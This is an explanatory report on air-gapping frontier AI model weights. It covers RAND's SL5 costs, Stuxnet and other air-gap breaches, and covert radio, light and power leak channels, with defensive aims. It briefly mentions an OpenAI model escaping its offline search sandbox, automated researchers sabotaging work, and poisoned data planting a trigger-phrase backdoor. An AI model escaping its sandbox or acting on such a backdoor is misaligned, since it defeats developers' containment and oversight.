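RAND's experts disagreed most about the SL4 and SL5 measures that would harm productivity, collaboration and company culture. Some argued that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens. Others thought such a cut was unnecessary, impractical or unjustified. The experts' estimates of what the strictest measures would cost also varied widely.

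Researchers would have to work in secure rooms instead of at home, and do without phones and video calls while on the network. At least two authorised people must be present in a Red Zone at all times. Anyone who enters without an escort must meet the strictest of the standard's five vetting levels. Everyone else, including visiting technicians, needs a vetted escort throughout. In a large cluster, where hardware fails daily or even hourly, escorting technicians could occupy several people around the clock.

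RAND's security levels are cumulative, so the SL3 rule that production systems install critical security updates within seven days still applies at SL5, where every update must also pass a much stricter review. Reviewers who rush to meet the deadline might let in a malicious update, but known flaws stay open until the review is finished. The air gap makes delay less dangerous because fewer attackers can reach those flaws, though an insider or a compromised experiment still could.

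RAND also puts security above uptime. If a critical system fails, nobody may connect an outside device to repair it, even briefly. A fault that a hardware supplier could diagnose remotely within an hour might require a vetted engineer to travel to the site.

*Training across several sites.* A courier who delivers 2 terabytes on disk in four hours averages about 1.1 gigabits per second. The problem is the delay, because if a training step takes ten seconds, a daily delivery lets sites exchange gradients once every 8,640 steps instead of at every step.

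Thiergart and colleagues suggest the daily exchange for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from scores for its results, so each site can generate many attempts between exchanges. But the sites' copies of the model would diverge during the day. A developer that can fit its whole run into one building avoids this problem.

A full air gap would cut off the live web, so researchers would need internal copies of papers, documentation and software libraries, which would immediately start going out of date. Models learning to search can practise on a stored copy of the web. OpenAI's models did this in September 2026 until one found a way online. Training a model to make bookings or fill in forms is harder, because a stored page doesn't respond like a live service. The developer would have to build working imitations of those services inside the network.

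OpenAI's response to the July incidents shows some of these drawbacks on a small scale. After the company paused tools that could access the internet, it fairly quickly restored a more limited way to run code. It then had to check separately whether each research workload could safely resume, and some needed further changes. Moving an entire research programme behind an air gap would be a much larger change.

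### Can a developer afford an air gap in a race?

A developer that accepts all this alone may fall behind competitors that do not. It also has a strong incentive to adopt a weaker arrangement and still call it an air gap. The case for an air gap depends on how much isolation slows research and how much it reduces the chance of theft, and both are uncertain.

As an illustration, suppose a developer leads its closest rival by six months, an air gap would slow its research by 10% for two years, and a theft would wipe out the whole lead. The slowdown costs 2.4 months:

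24 months × 10% = 2.4 months

2.4 ÷ 6 = 40%

Judged only by its effect on the expected lead, the air gap is worthwhile if it cuts the chance of theft over those two years by at least 40 percentage points. With a 5% slowdown, the threshold falls to 20 points. The calculation leaves out the harm a thief could do with the model, and counting that harm would strengthen the case for isolation. It also assumes that stealing the weights gives a thief the whole lead. Research ideas matter too, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that some can leak to someone who glimpses a screen.

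Thiergart and colleagues answer the productivity objection for the case they mainly plan for, a developer close to fully automating AI research. They cite OpenAI's expectation of automated researchers by 2028 and a January 2026 statement by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI might be one to two years from autonomously building its successor. At that stage, they argue, a frontier model's value comes increasingly from doing research inside the company rather than from serving customers. Models don't need phones, video calls or remote working, and most of their research can take place behind an air gap.

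This is a good reply to the complaint about secure rooms, but the other drawbacks remain. Automated researchers still need current information, large amounts of computing power inside the SL5 Network and approval for code that touches the weights. Using them also makes the developer more dependent on its models' good behaviour. Version 0.1 of the standard contains no measures designed specifically for misaligned models, and a model that does most of the research has far more opportunities for sabotage than a typical spy.

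A full air gap would also make it hard to serve customers. OpenAI wrote in 2024 that nearly all the benefit of weights to society comes from using them online. The SL5 Network has no public service, so a developer that wants to sell access to a covered model needs another, more exposed copy elsewhere. It could instead keep its strongest model inside the network and sell a weaker one, but it would lose revenue.

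The SL5 Task Force aims to let American developers activate SL5 within three to six months of deciding to, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. Developers would prepare the slow parts, such as buildings and hardware, in advance, but postpone most of the disruption to normal work until activation. This makes sense if they can recognise the right moment. If they wait too long, an attacker may already have copied the weights or planted malicious code in the systems they then move inside the gap. The Institute thinks that, on the current path, automated AI research will probably arrive before SL5 does.

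### Long-distance links and hidden attacks

Thiergart and colleagues do not know whether anyone can adequately secure a long-distance link against the most capable states, even with several encryptors in series. If it can be done, they might relax the rule that large transfers between enclaves travel on physical media, which would make training across several sites more practical. If not, the rule stays, and the encrypted links between the other parts of the SL5 Network would also be hard to justify, because an attacker who broke into one could reach the researchers' systems.

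A "fail-closed" encryptor cuts the connection when it breaks, so no unprotected data gets through. With two in series, a fault in either one stops all traffic. The developer therefore needs spare routes, but each one needs its own encryptors and gives an attacker another target. Thiergart and colleagues have not settled how to arrange these routes. They also ask whether commercial encryptors are good enough or developers need NSA-certified equipment, which only the government and its contractors can get.

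The other major uncertainty is the screening of incoming data. A poisoned dataset might teach a model to behave normally until a particular phrase appears in its input, then insert a flaw into the code it writes. The attacker doesn't need a connection to the cluster to trigger the behavior, because the phrase can arrive months later in another dataset.

Thiergart and colleagues require developers to invest in detection research, but no agreed way exists to test or certify a screening system. A developer can measure how well its software catches known attacks, but a capable state would try to design a new one and might test it in advance against similar software. Stricter filters would catch more attacks, but they would also discard more good data and give reviewers more false alarms.

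Thiergart and colleagues have not decided even whether the enclave should be a separate rack, room or building. They also let a company's own chief security officer certify that its facilities meet the rules, but ask whether this gives any meaningful assurance compared with government accreditation. Without an outside inspector, a forgotten maintenance line could stay connected for years in a network that everyone believes is air-gapped.

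## How did Stuxnet and other operations cross air gaps?

In the best-documented breaches of isolated networks, people carried the data across the air gap, usually on USB drives and often without knowing it, so the attackers did not need an overlooked network connection. Sabotage requires only a way into the network, but espionage also requires a way to get data out. A low-capacity channel is enough for documents, while stealing a whole archive requires moving far more data.

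### Sabotage: Stuxnet at Natanz

Stuxnet is malware designed to damage the centrifuges at Natanz, Iran's uranium enrichment plant. Most observers attribute it to the United States and Israel. The centrifuges separated uranium isotopes by spinning uranium gas very fast. Siemens industrial controllers, small computers with no screen or keyboard, set the speeds and worked the valves. Albright, Brannan and Walrond noted in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (2010) that these control systems had no internet connection.

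Engineers wrote the programs for the plant's controllers on ordinary Windows computers, often laptops, and many controllers accepted a new program only from a laptop plugged directly into them. The plant's isolation therefore depended on every laptop brought inside being free of malware.

In *To Kill a Centrifuge*, Langner (2013) analysed the malware's code and footage from inside the plant. He described an early version of Stuxnet that someone submitted to a public virus-scanning service in 2007, where no antivirus company recognised it. This version could not spread across a network by itself. Someone had to install it on an engineer's computer or supply an infected configuration file, which released the malware when an engineer opened it in Siemens's programming software.

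The 2009 version of Stuxnet copied itself through local networks and onto USB drives. Langner takes this as a sign that the attackers had lost direct access to the engineers' computers, or had never had such access for the part of the plant they now wanted to reach. The *Primary Stuxnet Advisory* from ICS-CERT, the US government's team for industrial security, listed several ways Stuxnet spread, including USB devices, shared network folders, project files, database files and a flaw in the Windows print service.

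Every copy of Stuxnet recorded the computers it had passed through, so the security company Symantec could reconstruct part of its route in the *W32.Stuxnet Dossier* (2011). Symantec collected 3,280 samples and traced about 12,000 infections back to ten starting points in five organisations, all with a presence in Iran. The attackers returned to some of these organisations several times between June 2009 and May 2010. At one of them, the same USB drive infected three computers.

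Symantec did not name the five organisations. Langner argues that the attackers targeted contractors, who had weaker security than Natanz but legitimate access to it. He reasons that the contractors' staff would eventually carry their laptops and USB drives past the guards and connect them to the plant's most sensitive systems. Symantec also thought that a contractor or an insider probably carried the malware in, but labelled its account of the entry as speculation. Albright and colleagues suggested that Natanz employees might instead have picked up the malware on their own computers and taken it to work.

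### An attack with no one at the controls

The attackers could not count on communicating with Stuxnet once it was inside the plant, so they built every function needed for the sabotage into the malware. It could contact outside servers when it had a connection, and newer copies could update older ones on the same local network. But the attack on the centrifuges started automatically when conditions in the plant matched the attackers' specifications.

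Langner found two separate attacks in Stuxnet. The older one closed the valves that let gas out of the centrifuges while gas kept flowing in, and the rising pressure put extra stress on the rotors. Before closing the valves, it recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings, which it then played back in a loop so that operators in the control room saw nothing unusual.

The newer attack changed the rotors' speed about once a month. It either drove them up to 84,600 turns a minute for 15 minutes, or slowed them almost to a halt and brought them back up, which took them through speeds at which they vibrate and can break. Albright and colleagues calculated that the wall of a rotor at the higher speed would move at 443 metres per second, and that its aluminium could withstand about 440 to 450. They doubted that the motors reached full speed before each attack ended. This version suspended the controller's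 normal program, so any display that took its figures from the controller would have kept showing the last speed before the attack, without the need for faked readings.

Without live control, the attackers could not call the attack off, and after Iran blocked the outside servers in August 2010, they could no longer monitor or modify the campaign. The older attack also could not adapt when Iran changed the number of centrifuges in a cascade, which according to Langner would have made it useless. The attackers therefore had to know the plant in great detail beforehand. Langner believes they tested the malware on a working copy of a cascade with real uranium gas.

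A source told the Dutch newspaper *de Volkskrant* that Michael Hayden, the CIA's director at the time, had put the cost of Stuxnet at $1 billion to $2 billion. Security researchers Costin Raiu and Mikko Hypponen doubted the figure. If the figure is right, Stuxnet cost at least as much as the largest operation that RAND's SL5 is meant to withstand.

### How much damage did it do?

Albright and colleagues inferred from the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspection reports that Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges at the plant in late 2009 or early 2010. That was more than a tenth of the 8,692 installed at the peak in November 2009. By February 2010, Iran had disconnected centrifuges in 11 of the 18 cascades in one section.

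The IR-1 broke often anyway. Officials close to the agency said that as many as 10% could fail in a year:

8,692 × 10% ≈ 870 centrifuges

Losing 1,000 centrifuges in a few months was unusual, but not so far outside the plant's experience that only sabotage could explain it. Albright and colleagues also considered a badly made batch as a possible cause. The malware checked for two makes of frequency converter, a device that sets a motor's speed, and they could not confirm that Natanz used them. Iran's output of enriched uranium rose over the same months, though it stayed well below what the machines should have produced.

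Iran's president, Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, admitted that software had caused problems in a "limited number" of centrifuges. Langner estimates that Stuxnet set the programme back by two years, but says outsiders don't know how many controllers it infected. He thinks the attackers deliberately limited the damage because wrecking hundreds of machines at once would have exposed the operation.

### Who carried it in?

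Journalists have published two accounts of how Stuxnet got into Natanz. Zetter and Modderkolk (2019), in *Revealed*, reported that the Dutch intelligence service AIVD had recruited an Iranian engineer, who got into the plant by posing as a mechanic for a front company. He either brought the malware in on a USB drive or infected the computer of an engineer at the plant, according to SC Media's summary, *Dutch agency recruited Iranian mole to help U.S. and Israel*.

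In January 2024, Modderkolk published a different account in *de Volkskrant*. It identified the agent as Erik van Sabben, a Dutch engineer who worked for a transport company in Dubai, and one source said the malware came in on a water pump he installed. SecurityWeek's *Dutch Engineer Used Water Pump to Get Billion-Dollar Stuxnet Malware* included Langner's objection that "a water pump cannot carry a copy of Stuxnet". Hayden could not confirm the story because the details are still classified. Van Sabben died in a motorcycle accident two weeks after the attack, and it is unclear whether he knew what he was delivering. Erasmus University Rotterdam's *The Stuxnet Operation* discusses the argument that Modderkolk's article started in the Netherlands about what the intelligence services knew and what they told ministers.

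Both accounts concern the operation around 2007. An on-site helper fits the early version of Stuxnet, which could not spread without one. The 2009 and 2010 waves could have reached the plant through unwitting contractors. The difference matters to defenders because vetting might catch a recruited agent but not an honest technician with an infected laptop.

### Espionage: small files on shared drives

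In 2008 the agent.btz worm spread through US military networks, including classified ones not connected to the internet. William Lynn, then deputy defense secretary, wrote in *Foreign Affairs* in 2010 that it began with an infected flash drive in a laptop at a base in the Middle East, and that a foreign intelligence agency had put the code on the drive. *Четырнадцать месяцев позора Пентагона после похода за флешками в соседний ларек* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian-language retrospective, traces the trouble to flash drives from a nearby stall and describes fourteen months of embarrassment for the Pentagon. The two accounts can both be true if the agency planted infected drives where soldiers were likely to buy them.

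People used USB drives because their work required them. The Register's *US Air Force Pilots Used Malware-laden USB Drives* (2026) describes pilots who planned missions in Afghanistan with infected drives. Some researchers attribute the agent.btz malware to Turla, a hacking group usually linked to Russia, but others are unconvinced. The Pentagon has not published how much data, if any, left its classified networks.

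Agent.btz was one of many such tools. The security company ESET (2021) reviewed the 17 malware frameworks then publicly known to have targeted air-gapped networks, some built 15 years apart. A framework is a set of malicious programs that work together across the gap. ESET counted only frameworks with a hidden offline channel between the isolated computer and the attacker.

Every framework ESET studied was built for espionage, although at least one also had a role in sabotage, and all of them used USB drives to carry data across the gap. More than three quarters used malicious shortcut files or Windows' automatic start feature, either to infect the first isolated computer or to spread from there. All the malware ESET found targeted Windows, whereas training clusters mostly run Linux. That gives a cluster some protection from old tools but little from an attacker able to write new ones, and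 visiting technicians' laptops may well run Windows.

ESET divides the frameworks by how the attacker communicates with the isolated network. In most cases, the attacker first infects an ordinary internet-connected computer, often by email, and waits for someone to carry a USB drive between that computer and the isolated network. In the rarer "offline" cases, an accomplice on site prepares the drive and collects the results.

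About half of the frameworks could only send data out, so the attackers had to decide in advance which files to look for. The rest could also receive commands, but most supported only a few, such as collecting files whose names matched a pattern or running a program from the drive.

GoldenJackal, a spying group that ESET could not tie to any country, used the two-way method against a South Asian embassy in Belarus in 2019. ESET published its reconstruction in 2024. A full exchange took several trips:

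1. Malware on a computer with internet access copies itself onto a USB drive that an employee has plugged in.
2. The employee uses the drive in an isolated computer and sets off the malware, which writes a description of that computer onto the drive.
3. When the drive returns to the first computer, the malware sends the description to the attackers, and their server replies with programs for the isolated computer.
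4. The employee takes the drive back across the gap, and the new programs run without any further action by the user.
5. On the next trip back, the drive carries out whatever files those programs have collected.

The employee makes all of these trips in the course of ordinary work. The attackers have to wait for each one, so a single request and reply may take days or weeks. ESET never found the program that copied files from the isolated computers onto the drive, or the one that first put the malware there, and had to infer both from the rest of the chain. GoldenJackal was little known, but within five years it had a second, more flexible set of tools, which it used against a government organisation in an EU country from May 2022 to March 2024.

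The amounts of data involved were small compared with AI model weights. *Yet Another Government-Sponsored Malware* (Schneier, 2016) discusses ProjectSauron, a state-sponsored tool that reserved several hundred megabytes in a hidden part of each USB drive. The drive looked like an approved device to the infected computer, so software meant to stop data leaks did not block it. ProjectSauron operated undetected for five years.

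In March 2024, during relief work after an earthquake, Japan's army received eight USB drives, six of them infected with a virus previously linked to a Chinese hacking group. Newsweek's *Fake USB Sticks Spread China-Linked Virus in Japan’s Army* (2026), which relays a report in the newspaper *Nikkei*, reports that more than 50 computers had been connected to infected drives. Nearly half of those computers handled classified data, such as unit movements. The army's rules already required staff to scan drives on arrival and during use, but scanning did not catch the infection. It came to light only eleven months later, in February 2025, after a soldier complained that his computer was slow. Newsweek's account gives no sign that data left the network.

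### Bulk theft by insiders

In 2009 and 2010 Chelsea Manning, a US Army intelligence analyst in Iraq, copied hundreds of thousands of documents from a classified network for WikiLeaks without malware. Manning had authorised access to the network, as did a very large number of military and diplomatic staff. The military had restricted USB drives after agent.btz, but Manning's workstation could still write CDs. Manning brought in rewritable discs that looked like music CDs, copied files onto them and carried them out. The largest set by number of pages was about 250,000 diplomatic cables. *The Guardian*, one of the newspapers that published them, put their size at 1.6 gigabytes of text, which fits on three CDs.

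The CIA lost far more in spring 2016, when an employee stole documents about its hacking tools, according to the agency's *WikiLeaks Task Force Final Report* (2017). The report called the theft the largest data loss in the agency's history. WikiLeaks began publishing the documents in March 2017 under the name "Vault 7". Part of the report is public because prosecutors later used it as evidence in court. *Wyden Questions Intelligence Community Cybersecurity Following Damning CIA Report*, from Senator Ron Wyden's office, describes how he then obtained a redacted copy.

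The tools were stored on DevLAN, a network where the CIA's hackers developed software. The task force described systems of this type as not connected to the agency's main network. It did not call DevLAN air-gapped, but as with an air-gapped network, a thief had to carry the data out of the building on a physical device.

The task force estimated the loss at between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes. The range is so wide because DevLAN had no user activity monitoring or adequate server logs from which to reconstruct what the thief had copied. Users also shared administrator passwords. Most of the sensitive tools were open to everyone on the network, not just the people who worked on them, and old data stayed available indefinitely. There were no effective controls on removable media.

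DevLAN had passed its security certification and met every requirement in force at the time. Its staff had put building new tools ahead of protecting them, and the CIA had been slow to extend the monitoring on its main network to isolated ones. Isolation can make a network seem safe enough without the precautions expected on a connected one. The CIA learned of the theft only when WikiLeaks announced it, and the task force admitted that if the thief had secretly given the data to another state, the agency might still not know.

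In 2022 a jury convicted Joshua Schulte, a former CIA software developer, of the theft. Prosecutors said he had restored his administrator access after the agency revoked it, then copied backup files. Backups are an obvious target on a training cluster too, since checkpoints are backups of the weights.

The task force judged with moderate confidence that WikiLeaks did not have DevLAN's "Gold" folder, which held several terabytes of final tool versions. The folder was better protected than the rest, WikiLeaks had published older versions when newer ones would have been more useful, and the folder's size made it harder to take out. This is about the best real-world evidence that large size protects data from an insider. It also suggests that the actual loss was closer to the low estimate, because a few more terabytes would probably not have stopped a thief who could take 34.

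### What do these cases mean for weights?

| Case | Way in | Way out | Amount moved | Control that would have mattered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet, from about 2007 | Laptops, USB drives and engineering files, probably through contractors | None needed | About half a megabyte, inward | Barring outside laptops, and checking controller programs on a separate, trusted machine |
| Agent.btz, 2008 | USB drive | Not public | Not public | Blocking unapproved drives |
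| ProjectSauron, public in 2016 | Not clear | Hidden space on USB drives that looked approved | Several hundred megabytes per drive | Never letting a drive back out |
| GoldenJackal, 2019 | USB drive from an infected office computer | The same drive on its way back | Not known | Using each drive once, inward only |
| Japanese army, 2024–25 | Infected drives delivered to the army | None reported | Not reported | Screening on a separate system before use |
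| Manning, 2009–10 | Authorised access | Rewritable CDs | 1.6 gigabytes for the cables alone | Disabling disc writers, and alerts for mass copying |
| Vault 7, 2016 | Authorised access | Probably removable media | 180 gigabytes to 34 terabytes | Media controls, activity monitoring and separate access for each project |

Stuxnet, the most famous breach of an air gap, proves rather little about whether isolation can prevent the theft of model weights, though people often cite it as proof that isolation does not work. A 2-terabyte checkpoint is about four million times the size of Stuxnet, and while Stuxnet had to get into an isolated network, a thief would have to get the checkpoint out, past people who may be looking for it.

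Stuxnet is a much more useful precedent for sabotage. Just as it spread through infected engineering files, malware could enter a training cluster through the drivers, firmware updates and software packages that staff have to bring in, or through the diagnostic laptops that hardware technicians would like to plug in. The SL5 Standard's main defence here is to let only signed code run next to the weights. But the attackers behind Stuxnet had obtained signing certificates from two hardware companies, so Windows accepted their drivers as genuine. A signature shows only that someone used the right key, so the developer still has to protect the key and review the code it signs.

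Langner also wrote that the usual response to Stuxnet, recommending air gaps, antivirus software and security patches, showed a failure to understand the attack, because at the controller level it had used legitimate product features, not bugs. His criticism applies fairly well to AI training. A saboteur who slightly alters the learning rate, which sets how far each step changes the weights, does not need to exploit a flaw, because the training software is designed to accept such changes.

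Another piece of malware, fast16, may be a closer parallel to the sabotage of a training run. It dates from 2005, but the security company SentinelOne described it only in April 2026. Fast16 tampered with the results of high-precision calculation software. The Hacker News (2026) reported that it was also meant to spread through a facility so that every computer would make equivalent errors. An engineer who repeated a suspicious calculation on another computer would then have got the same wrong answer and trusted it. SentinelOne found signs that the United States may have developed it, according to SecurityWeek's *Pre-Stuxnet Sabotage Malware ‘Fast16’ Linked to US-Iran Cyber Tensions*. Nobody has shown that fast16 crossed an air gap, but its method would suit an air-gapped network because it needs no contact with the attacker.

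A developer can defend against both tricks by checking the training run from outside the systems an attacker might control. For example, it could repeat a small random sample of training steps on separate machines with independently installed software and compare the results. A patient saboteur might still escape detection by making changes no larger than the normal rounding differences between runs.

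For espionage tools, the difficulty is the size of the load. Suppose that a hidden area on a USB drive holds 500 megabytes, in line with ProjectSauron:

2 × 10¹² bytes ÷ (5 × 10⁸ bytes per trip) = 4,000 trips

At one trip every working day, that takes about 16 years. A checkpoint compressed 16-fold, to 125 gigabytes, would take 250 trips, or one year. These estimates offer limited reassurance, because drives have grown since 2016 and an attacker could hide the compressed copy in a fraction of a modern drive's space. Keeping every delivered drive inside stops this kind of theft, and would have ended GoldenJackal's exchange at the second step.

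Vault 7 is the closest precedent for stealing weights. The thief had legitimate access to an isolated network, and even the lowest estimate of the data taken, 180 gigabytes, is large enough for a full checkpoint of a 2-terabyte model after 16-fold compression. The highest estimate is large enough for 17 uncompressed checkpoints. RAND's SL5 limits would have made such a theft much harder. For a model of that size, a thief would have needed nine approved drives to take out 180 gigabytes, and the 50-gigabyte monthly limit would have stretched the theft over nearly four months. These limits work only if someone enforces them, and DevLAN was certified even though it had no such controls.

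Manning's case is more like the theft of research ideas than the theft of weights, because the files were small. RAND's monthly limit would allow thirty times as much data as the cables contained. The only real remedy for the theft of files that small is to let fewer people read them.

### Do the known cases understate what states can do?

The evidence above comes only from operations that somebody discovered. There are good reasons to think that others are missing, possibly including the best ones. Security companies find new malware mostly through reports that their products send back from customers' computers. An air-gapped computer sends no such reports, which ESET calls a significant blind spot. The security industry had missed three of the 17 frameworks in ESET's review. ESET knew of them only from CIA documents that an insider stole and that were leaked as Vault 7, and it had never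 found a sample.

Long delays before discovery support the same conclusion. Fast16 took about 21 years to become public. Langner thinks the early version of Stuxnet might never have been discovered if its developers had not left its code inside the later, much noisier version. Most of the cases in the table became known through luck or publicity, such as a slow computer in Itami or a WikiLeaks announcement.

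The known cases also leave out failed attempts to cross air gaps. An intelligence service that gave up on an isolated network, or whose infected drive was never plugged in, has no reason to say so, and the network's owner may never find out. The public record therefore shows some of the ways an air gap can fail, but not how often it does. ESET does observe that breaking into an isolated network takes far more resources than attacking a connected one, and that all the groups known to have built frameworks for this were well-organised and persistent.

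Undetected operations matter a great deal for sabotage. A developer should assume that a leading state can get a small program into an isolated cluster if it tries for long enough, since several groups have already done something similar and the better ones have probably gone undetected. Bulk theft leaves less room for unknown methods, because terabytes still have to leave through a cable or on a physical object, and a developer can count both. A state's most promising hidden advantage is probably a recruited employee who is allowed to carry drives.

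The same doubt applies to leaks by radio, sound or heat. Researchers have demonstrated many of these, but ESET found no confirmed case of an attacker using one. Its advice to deal with USB drives first is sensible, but the lack of confirmed cases is weak evidence that nobody uses these channels, because the victims would be the networks least able to report an attack. The amount of data each channel can physically carry is a better guide to the risk.

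## Can weights leak from a building with no network connection?

A computer with no network connection still gives off radio waves, heat, sound and light, and its power use rises and falls with its workload. Malware inside the machine can vary any of these in a pattern that a nearby receiver can decode. Most channels researchers have demonstrated are far too slow to carry a checkpoint, though a few recent ones are fast enough to need a closer look. Even the slowest could leak an encryption key in a day or two.

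### How an isolated machine can transmit

Many of the demonstrations come from Mordechai Guri's group at Ben-Gurion University in Israel. The university's *Mind the gap this researcher steals data with noise light and magnets* describes some of the earlier ones, including a computer that leaked data through its fan noise and a hard-drive light that blinked data to a camera on a drone outside a window.

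Malware can produce a signal by alternating between heavy and light computation, which changes the processor's heat, magnetic field and current. It can also operate a component directly, such as a speaker or a status light. The receiver only has to tell two states apart, one for 0 and one for 1. In *SmartAttack* (Guri, 2025), a computer's speaker played two tones too high for people to hear, one for each state. An infected smartwatch picked them up and could pass the data on over its own wireless connection.

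*Bit2Watt* (2026) is closer to a training cluster because it varied the workload of a GPU, the kind of chip most clusters train on, and recovered the data from the power draw. *SPECTER* (Choi, Jung and Yoon, 2026) changed the power state of USB devices so that a phone charging from the computer could read the message from its own battery status. Monitoring USB file transfers would miss this because the data never crosses the USB data lines. *xLED* (2017) sent data through the status lights on routers and switches, which data centers have in large numbers.

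The fastest channels use radio. Guri's *RAMBO* (2024) made a computer's memory emit radio signals. *TEMPEST-LoRa* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2025) made video cables emit signals that imitate LoRa, a long-range, low-power radio system for sensors. Other people's LoRa base stations might then receive and forward the stolen data, so the attacker may not need any equipment near the building. In July 2026, The Hacker News reported a much faster video-cable channel developed at Shandong University (*New TrojPix Attack Leaks Data From Air-Gapped Systems via Video Cable Emissions*).

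The table also includes older results. The results for heat and mains current come from a comparison by Choi and colleagues. Those for magnetic fields and BitJabber, a fast memory channel, come from *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), a survey by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI.

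| Medium | Distance or receiver | Bits per second | 2 terabytes at the top rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat | Neighbouring computer | 1–8 per *hour* | 230 million years |
| USB power | Charging phone, or a view of the device | 0.2–1 | 500,000 years |
| Ultrasound | Smartwatch more than 6 metres away | 5–50 | 10,000 years |
| Magnetic field | 1.5 metres, through a metal cage | 40 | 13,000 years |
| GPU power draw | Power measurement | 100 | 5,000 years |
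| Mains current | Sensor on the electrical wiring | 10–1,000 | 500 years |
| Light | Line of sight | 10–1,000 per light | 500 years |
| Radio from memory (*RAMBO*) | Nearby receiver | Hundreds | More than 500 years |
| Radio from a video cable (*TEMPEST-LoRa*) | 40 metres indoors | 21,000 | 24 years |
| Radio from memory (BitJabber) | Through 15 centimetres of concrete | 100,000 | 5 years |
| Radio from memory (BitJabber) | Point-blank | 300,000 | 20 months |
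| Radio from a video cable (TrojPix) | Up to 208 metres, in a separate test from the top speed | 8.1 million | 23 days |

### Keys are at risk long before weights

At 1,000 bits per second, a checkpoint takes centuries:

1.6 × 10¹³ bits ÷ 1,000 bits per second = 1.6 × 10¹⁰ seconds ≈ 500 years

A 256-bit encryption key takes under half a minute even at a hundredth of that speed:

256 bits ÷ 10 bits per second = 25.6 seconds

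These channels therefore threaten keys, passwords and short descriptions of research methods much more than they threaten weights, training datasets and large archives. A 10-kilobyte file of source code, long enough to hold a valuable training trick, would take 27 minutes to send at the smartwatch's top speed.

If an encryption key leaks, a thief can still obtain a developer's weights, for example by decrypting an intercepted drive that was carrying checkpoints between enclaves.

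### Faster channels and parallel senders

TrojPix is the most serious challenge to the idea that weights are protected by their size. At its top speed, it would take about 34 hours to transmit a checkpoint compressed 16-fold. SC Media's *New TrojPix technique uses screen pixels to exfiltrate data from air-gapped computers* (2026) reports that the malware needs no administrator rights, only the ability to draw on the screen, and can make the display look switched off.

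But TrojPix needs a working video cable. Accelerator servers normally run without monitors, and workstations that do have monitors shouldn't hold the weights. In the SL5 design, a thief would have to get the weights past the enclave's bandwidth cap before they could reach a researcher's screen. A developer should keep displays off any machine that can read a checkpoint, or connect them with fibre-optic video cables, which SC Media lists as a countermeasure.

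Memory is harder to remove, because every server needs it. At the speed BitJabber reached at point-blank range, sending the compressed checkpoint would take 39 days. MIRI puts the range at about 3 metres for a computer in an ordinary metal case, so the receiver would probably have to be inside the data hall.

With light, an intruder who controls a thousand servers can send data a thousand times as fast as with one, because a camera can follow many lights at once. A thousand lights at 1,000 bits per second each would carry 1 megabit per second, enough to send the compressed checkpoint in 12 days. Solid walls and a ban on cameras block this method.

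Radio signals are harder to combine because they interfere with each other. Sun and colleagues suggest that infected machines could transmit at different times, but taking turns on the same channel doesn't increase the total speed. To go faster, each machine would need its own frequency band or its own nearby receiver.

The machines could instead send the same signal together to make it stronger, but this gains surprisingly little. MIRI's analysis rests on the Shannon–Hartley theorem, which gives the highest rate C at which a channel can carry data:

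C = B × log₂(1 + S/N)

B is the width of the frequency band in hertz, S is the signal power and N is the noise power. If the signal starts as strong as the noise, making it 1,000 times stronger raises the maximum rate only tenfold.

Noise from thousands of other machines helps the defender by making a single infected server's signal harder to pick out. Malware that controlled a whole training job might overcome this by making all the accelerators speed up and slow down together. This would cause large swings in the building's power draw, but they would still form only one channel, which would carry data slowly.

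### Eavesdropping without malware

Processors also leak information about weights unintentionally. In *Kraken*, Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) recorded the radio emissions of an Nvidia RTX 4090 graphics card running a language model with about a billion weights. They could narrow down the value of a single weight from a metre away, through glass. This took 2 million recordings, and they assumed that the attacker already knew the seven preceding weights.

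Without that assumption, they estimate that recovering one weight could take up to 2⁴⁴ (about 18 trillion) guesses, even under favourable conditions. A frontier model may have a trillion weights. Horvath and colleagues say that exploiting the leak from a distance is not yet practical and that metal shielding would stop it.

### Planted hardware and incoming commands

Distance matters much less if the receiver is hidden inside the building. It could sit next to a server for months and store the signals it picks up, or forward them over a mobile network. But an insider who can plant a receiver and collect it later could probably steal a drive, which would be far quicker.

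Planted transmitters are more worrying because they don't share the limits of ordinary computer parts. MIRI cites an experiment that used ultrasound to send 17 megabits per second through 63.5 millimetres of steel. At that speed, sending 2 terabytes would take less than 11 days. The experiment needed special transducers attached with gel to clean, flat metal, and an inspector would have a reasonable chance of finding them. A hidden optical fibre could be faster and harder to spot.

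Radio can also carry commands inward. *Talking to the Airgap* (Staat, Davidovich and Paar, 2025) showed that malicious code can turn an ordinary microcontroller board with no radio into a receiver. The board picked up signals from tens of metres away, at up to 100 kilobits per second. A saboteur with a channel like this could wait for the right moment or change the target, which Stuxnet's makers could not do.

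### How reliable are the laboratory results?

The quality of the experiments varies. Sun and colleagues tested several brands of monitor and cable, sent 1,000 packets in each reliability test, and received signals through concrete walls. The *Bit2Watt* test sent only 50 bits without error, so the true error rate could still be as high as about 6%. When Choi and colleagues tested radio reception, their antenna was touching the USB cable.

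Guri's error rates are erratic. At 50 bits per second, the laptop's signal failed completely at 8 metres and arrived perfectly at 9. All the reported error rates are multiples of 1/24, which suggests each came from a single short message.

These weaknesses make bulk theft look even less likely, but they do little to protect keys, which are short enough for malware to resend until they get through. In all the demonstrations except *Kraken*, the attacker must first get malware onto the machine. Past attacks using infected USB drives show that a capable state can often do that.

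### Shielding and filters

TEMPEST is the US and NATO name for standards that limit what an eavesdropper can learn from a computer's emissions. Thiergart and colleagues require TEMPEST measures in every Red Zone. These include radio shielding, as well as dedicated power conditioning to keep an eavesdropper from reading the machines' activity off the power line. Staff must connect all equipment by cable and remove or disable its wireless parts.

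Racks in a Weight Enclave also need their own shielded enclosures that meet the NSA 94-106 specification. MIRI reports that some such enclosures weaken radio signals by 100 decibels, a factor of 10 billion, across most of the relevant frequencies. Since radio power falls with the square of the distance, this is like moving the receiver 100,000 times further away. The longest range that Sun and colleagues measured, 132 metres, would shrink to about a millimetre.

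An AI rack is unlikely to do so well in practice, because it needs openings for air, coolant, power cables and optical fibres. Thiergart and colleagues haven't decided whether racks must meet the full NSA specification or a reduced one, or how to isolate the power, cooling and fire-suppression systems that several Red Zones share.

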